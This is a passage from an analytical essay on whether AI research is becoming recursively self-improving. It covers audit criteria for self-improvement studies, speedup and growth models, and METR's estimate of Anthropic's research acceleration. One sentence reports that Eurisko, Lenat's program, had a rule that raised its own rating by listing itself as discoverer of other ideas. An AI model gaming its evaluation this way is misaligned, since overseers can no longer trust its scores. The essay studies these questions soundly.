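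The second reply depends on whether anyone can supply a training signal, and for small experiments they can. Eight attempts at a problem the size of those in TasteVal would take 320 hours of chip time. Eight attempts at each of a thousand such problems would take 320,000 hours and, at an assumed $2.50 an hour, cost $800,000, excluding the cost of running the models or building the problems. A leading laboratory could afford to repeat this many times. Companies also have records of thousands of past experiments, and a model could practise predicting their results.

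Decisions about the largest training runs offer far fewer examples. A company may complete only a few such runs a year, and each shows the result of only one set of choices. Human researchers face the same shortage and use small experiments to guide large ones. A model could do the same if its judgement carries over from small runs to large ones, but the evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic's weak-to-strong result didn't carry over cleanly to production models. The methods in the study by Chen and colleagues kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had practised on, though leading models are much larger still.

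Training a model to choose which problems deserve attention is harder still, because the available graders mostly measure what other researchers like. A model can learn something from those preferences and might match an average expert that way. To surpass the experts, it would need feedback from actual results, which can take years for a research direction.

OpenAI's staff report some progress even here. In interviews described by The Rundown AI, researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents scored lowest on pre-training in RSI Bench. Both findings can be true, because a researcher who discards nine bad suggestions and uses the tenth will remember the agent as helpful,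 but when a benchmark tests the agent working alone, all ten count towards its score.

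## Whether each round of improvement speeds up the next

AI already does a good part of AI research, but premise 4 also requires improvement to be recursive, meaning that each better model makes the next improvement come faster or cost less. A laboratory could release a better model every year without this feedback if people did the same work with the same tools each time.

### Structural and effective recursion

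*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports a distinction by Duan and colleagues between two senses in which improvement can be recursive. Recursion is structural when a system changes the mechanism that produces later changes, and its successors inherit and reuse the new mechanism. It is effective when the successors are measurably better in an independent assessment, on a comparable budget. An agent that rewrites its own instructions for finding improvements is structurally recursive even if the new instructions are worse. Duan and colleagues leave open whether effective gains build up reliably over many generations.

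Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could change how it searched, but its improvements eventually stopped. It searched using rules of thumb and could apply those rules to one another. In 1981 it designed a fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller, and it won again the next year under different game rules. But Lenat steered the program and claimed about 60% of the credit for the first win. One of its rules also gained a high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of other valuable ideas. From 1984 Lenat worked on Cyc, a project to write down the common-sense knowledge that such programs lacked.

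Scores from successive rounds are a poor test of whether the improvement procedure itself is getting better. Suppose a procedure raises a system's score from 50% to 60%, and a revised procedure then raises it to 66%. The second gain is smaller, but the remaining problems were probably harder, so the revised procedure may well be better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, recommend a swap test. Both procedures start from the same system, in this case the one that scored 50%, with the same budget, and an independent grader scores the results. If the old procedure reaches 60% and the new one reaches 64%, the procedure has improved.

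*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a similar test based on work. The successor must achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a larger one with the same resources. The producer must also have helped create the successor. Otherwise, a laboratory that bought more chips between rounds could mistake the resulting improvement for recursion.

### What published studies have tested

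Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 114 studies of self-improving AI, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. They distinguish five claims that such a study can make.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The final system is better | A comparison with the first system on tasks that played no part in choosing changes |
| Gains accumulate | An independent score after every round |
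| The process is repeatable | Two or more complete reruns |
| The improvement procedure got better | A swap test |
| Its gains are growing | Repeated swap tests, with the total cost |

Of the 90 studies, 90% tested the final system on something beyond the tasks used in development, but only 60% clearly used tasks that had played no part in selecting changes. Only 22% independently scored two or more reruns of the whole process. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improvement procedure, and 23 of these reported a related comparison, usually with favourable results. Only four compared an earlier procedure with a later one from the same starting point and with the same budget.

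A person also independently coded a random sample of the studies. The figures were lower, 45% for tasks unused in selection and 14% for reruns, but the contrast was the same.

Missing tests leave simpler explanations possible, though they don't show that the improvement procedures failed to improve. A system that tries a hundred changes and keeps the best may pick one that scored well by luck. In experiments that Chen and colleagues cite, up to 20.7% of the changes that existing evaluation methods accepted were false improvements. Researchers also need to compare the results with what the same amount of computing would have achieved without recursion, for example by having the original system make more attempts and keeping the best one. In addition, the most advanced work happens inside companies, which publish little of it.

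### A speedup that runs into a limit

A simple calculation shows how far automation can speed up research when it covers only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 of those hours' work at ten times the speed. The 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 hours. The whole is therefore about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so no speed on that part can make the whole more than 5 times faster. In general, if AI does a share a of the work at s times the speed, the overall speedup is

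1 / ((1 − a) + a / s).

| Share automated | 10 times the speed | 100 times the speed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The slow share includes time spent waiting for experiments to finish, as well as the work people do. The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they can move to projects that rely more on the tasks that have become faster, which increases the benefit.

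Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used economic models to estimate how much this increased research output. Coding is only part of research, but in every model Kwa tried, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. This is doubtful because the maintainers in METR's earlier study rejected many working fixes. Doubling researchers' output would also not double the pace of AI progress if they had to share the same chips.

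Even a large speedup of this kind isn't recursive by itself. A laboratory that became 3.6 times faster and stayed there would progress at a faster but steady pace. It would keep accelerating only if each new model raised either the share of work that AI does or the speed at which AI does it.

### How the gains add up

A second model describes what happens over many rounds. Let each round's gain be r times the gain of the round before. If the first gain is g, the total after many rounds approaches

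g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r),

as long as r is below 1. With r = 0.5, the total is only twice the first gain. With r = 1, every round adds the same amount and progress is steady. Above 1, it accelerates. Here are the totals when the first round adds 10 points:

| r | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | No limit |
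| 1.1 | 61 | 573 | No limit |

After five rounds, a process with r = 0.9, which will eventually die out, looks fairly similar to one with r = 1.1, which will take off. Benchmark scores are noisy enough to hide the difference.

In the *Agent-World* experiment described earlier, the second round of retraining added about a quarter as much as the first, so r was about 0.26. If r stayed at that value, the score would level off just below 39%, less than a percentage point above its level after the second round. But the same model diagnosed the failures in every round, so a low r is unsurprising. A better test would have each round's model diagnose the failures for the next round.

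Three things largely determine r for AI research. The first is how quickly the problems get harder. If researchers find the easy improvements first, a better AI may need all its extra ability just to match the previous round's gain.

Computing power also matters, because AI researchers and their experiments both run on chips. If each round needs experiments twice as large as the last, but the laboratory's computing power grows by only 50% between rounds, the experiments take a third longer each round, even when they yield as much improvement.

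The third is how much of the work is hard to grade. Models can't easily practise that work, so it tends to stay slow. If AI does 80% of the work and gets ten times faster at it each round, the overall speedup goes from 3.6 times to 4.8 and then to just under 5. Further gains soon add almost nothing, because the other 20% still takes as long as before.

### Why the time per round matters

Economists have models that include the first two of these factors. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord sets out a common version, in which A is the computing efficiency of AI systems that can already do research as well as people. With a fixed stock of chips, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to

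A^(1 + λ − β).

The number λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.7, for example, ten times as many researchers make progress about five times as fast. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When λ equals β, the exponent is 1 and growth is exponential. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, as in the loop that Genewein and colleagues describe, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller.

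In these models, any growth faster than exponential leads to a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve reaches infinity. Ord shows that this comes from using a simple power of A. If the growth rate is some other function f(A), the time needed to go from a starting level A₀ to infinity is

∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after 1 unit of time. If f(A) is A log A, A still grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% a month would also be faster than exponential without A reaching infinity at a finite date.

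This narrow exception becomes the normal case once Ord takes into account that AI improves in steps. A model helps to build its successor, which can help with the next model only once it is ready. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If each generation adds the square of the current level, a level that starts at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. The same rule would give an asymptote in a continuous model. But if each generation takes six months, only finitely many fit before any given date, so the level is still finite on that date.

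An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. In an example that Ord takes from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers running on computers double the speed of those computers in two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If generation times instead shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit and there is no asymptote, however much each generation adds.

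The size of each gain matters little, and gains can even shrink as long as their total grows without limit. In Ord's terms, the slope of a curve is the rise (the gain from each round) over the run (the time each round takes), and it can become infinite in a finite time only if the run shrinks.

The time each round takes almost certainly has a minimum. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that will soon stop helping if the model stays the same. Designing a better pre-training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

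A minimum time per generation rules out infinitely many generations in a finite time. Suppose the first generation takes six months, each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, and every generation adds the same amount of ability. Without a minimum, infinitely many generations would fit into five years. With a minimum of one month, the laboratory reaches it after 17 generations and a little over four years, then progresses steadily at six times its original pace. If each generation instead multiplies ability by a constant factor, progress settles into a fast exponential. Ord considers this quite plausible, and expects ability to level off later as it nears some other limit.

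Ord sees many of the same dangers even without an asymptote, because a laboratory working ten times as fast would make a decade of ordinary progress every year. He therefore suggests that regulators could require companies to report their generation times, particularly for pre-training and RLVR. Those figures would help, although no short run of measurements can establish whether an explosion is under way, because that depends on what happens much further along the curve.

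### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

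METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

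Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, 1.9 overstates the acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added recent unreleased models. People who looked only at public models could reasonably have attributed the jump to one unusually good release.

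According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers are confident that growth in Anthropic's training compute does not explain the acceleration. They guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, but call this judgement very uncertain. They think other causes probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 2, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. By the formula above, a laboratory would get that speedup by automating about half of its research and doing that half ten times as fast. This effect is large, but a one-off doubling is compatible with an r of 1 or less from now on. The claim that r is above 1 needs evidence that each new generation of models speeds up research by more than the last. A laboratory could look for this by giving two similar teams the same project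 and the same number of chips, but giving one an older model and the other a newer one.

METR reported that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't assess this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions. METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz infers that the private case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. But METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to combine it.

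Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

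The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because people have attached consequences to such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, goes further and thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

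Any such figure also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line by Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Similarly, a doubling in how fast Anthropic's index rises need not mean that the models are becoming useful twice as fast.

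### Broader ability or deeper ability

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Faster AI research could therefore be improving the abilities that are already easy to train while the others lag behind. Reed predicts such an outcome, with isolated AI becoming superintelligent mainly in programming.

There is good reason to expect deepening, because automated researchers choose between methods by their scores and so make most progress where the scores are trustworthy. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and observed that self-improvement is strongest where a formal verifier checks the results and weakest where a system relies only on its own judgement. They sorted the papers largely by keywords in titles and abstracts, so the survey is approximate, but it agrees with the evidence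 on self-judgement described earlier.

Ord points out that even unlimited computing would not obviously let current methods succeed in fields where no program can rate the results. A measure such as computing efficiency could therefore rise towards infinity while the system stayed worse than people at much intellectual work. METR's time horizon, a popular measure, is based on the length of tasks that models can complete. It could likewise rise to infinity if models became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even though they might still learn slowly or lack originality.

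In a small experiment by Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, a search program became faster without becoming able to solve more problems. The program repaired tiny logic programs by changing the operations inside them. When it learned from its failed attempts, it needed an average of about 10 checks per problem instead of 1,094, but it could solve exactly the same 2,187 problems as before. Letting it change all seven operations in a program, instead of only four, raised the number of solvable problems from 81 to 2,187. The experiment didn't use a neural network, so it illustrates the difference between solving problems faster and solving more of them, but doesn't measure that difference in AI research.

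Research can also aim directly at breadth. By the formula in the first section, a developer with coverage of 30% and a transfer ratio of 0.1 gets 37% of the possible gain from practice. Faster training on the tasks already covered would leave that share unchanged. Cheaper environments that doubled coverage would raise it to 64%, and a training method that raised the transfer ratio to 0.4 would raise it to 58%.

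Automated researchers can work on both. They can already build environments, and they can test how well a new training method transfers by training a model on some tasks and scoring it on others. This makes breadth easier to achieve than it first appears, because the research can have a grader even when the tasks the model is eventually used for do not. But every task in such an experiment also needs a grader. A method that carries skill from programming to spreadsheets would score well whether or not it helped with negotiation or strategy, so people would still have to check those separately.

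A laboratory that cares only about speeding up its own research also has a reason to widen the range of work its AI can do. If AI does 80% of the work at ten times human speed, research as a whole goes 3.6 times faster. Making the AI ten times faster again at that work raises the overall speedup to 4.8, while extending it to half of the remaining work at the original tenfold speed raises it to 5.3. The remaining work probably includes much of what is hardest to grade, such as choosing which problems to study.
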